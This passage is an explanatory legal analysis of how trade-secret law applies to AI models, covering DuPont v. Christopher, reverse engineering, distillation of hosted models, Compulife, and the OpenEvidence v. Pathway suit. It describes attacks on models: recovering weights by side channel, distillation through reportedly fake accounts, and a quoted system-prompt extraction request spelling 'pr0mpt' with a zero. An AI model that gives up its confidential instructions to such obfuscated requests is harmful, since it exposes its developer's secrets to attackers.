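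The law forbids acquiring such a secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, and espionage "through electronic or other means". It permits *reverse engineering*, or studying a product to work out how it was made. Pure observation can be legal or illegal under these rules.

In the classic case, from March 1969, an unknown client paid two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to photograph a DuPont plant in Texas from the air. The plant was still under construction, so parts of a secret process for making methanol were visible from above. The Christophers argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence.

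In *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that photographing an unfinished DuPont plant from the air was an improper way to obtain a trade secret, even without trespass. The judges thought that roofing over the site would be an enormous expense to prevent "a school boy's trick". Owners must put up ordinary fences, but need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage". The court applied Texas law and let DuPont's suit proceed, without finally deciding the facts.

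By analogy, someone who recovered a model's weights with an antenna in the next room would probably have used improper means, even though they changed nothing. But the same reasoning gives the developer some responsibility for protecting the model. Once a cheap defence against a published attack is available, a court might expect the developer to use it as an ordinary precaution.

Someone who buys a smart camera and measures its chip at home has a stronger defence, because they are studying a product they own. The EU Trade Secrets Directive, in its chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, permits people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is available to the public, or one that is lawfully in their possession if no valid legal duty limits what they may learn from it. In the United States, the defence covers only people who actually discovered the secret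 through reverse engineering. According to the Justice Department, a defendant can't escape prosecution by arguing that someone *could* have done so.

### Hosted models and terms of service

The law is less clear about hosted models, which customers can query but not download. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* presents both sides. A company that pays for access and studies the answers resembles one that buys a competitor's product and takes it apart. But the developer chose to offer only controlled access, and the customer agreed to terms that forbid using the answers to build a rival. The article found no published decision on distillation and considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into improper means. A Rutgers commentary raises the same question about contracts and notes that, according to the US Supreme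 Court, breaking a contract does not necessarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden discusses. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that collecting more quotes than any human could might be improper, and compared it with aerial photography. The precedent favours developers, but a large number of automated requests may be less damning when sent to an API, which is meant for programs, than to a website meant for people.

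How a customer obtained access may matter more than how many questions they asked. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the accounts in the Alibaba campaign were fake. If a court agreed, the accounts could count as misrepresentation, which the statute names as improper.

Industry custom could also affect the outcome, because the DuPont court judged improper means by accepted standards of commercial morality. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. A defendant could cite this testimony as evidence of what the industry accepts, although validating a model against another is different from training it on the other model's answers.

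In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued its competitor Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get access and then making dozens of attempts to extract proprietary information. In one request quoted in the complaint, the sender asked whether bacitracin is a certain type of antibiotic, then asked for the model's "pr0mpt", with a zero in place of the letter o. An attacker who sends such requests manipulates the input, but only to learn a secret.

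Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that the federal hacking law does not apply to public websites. JD Supra reports that Pathway also argued that prompting through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

The court never decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a similar case against Veracity Health soon afterwards. It planned to pursue its allegations about Pathway in the Doximity suit, but Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, whose coverage runs to November 2025, lists no ruling on them.
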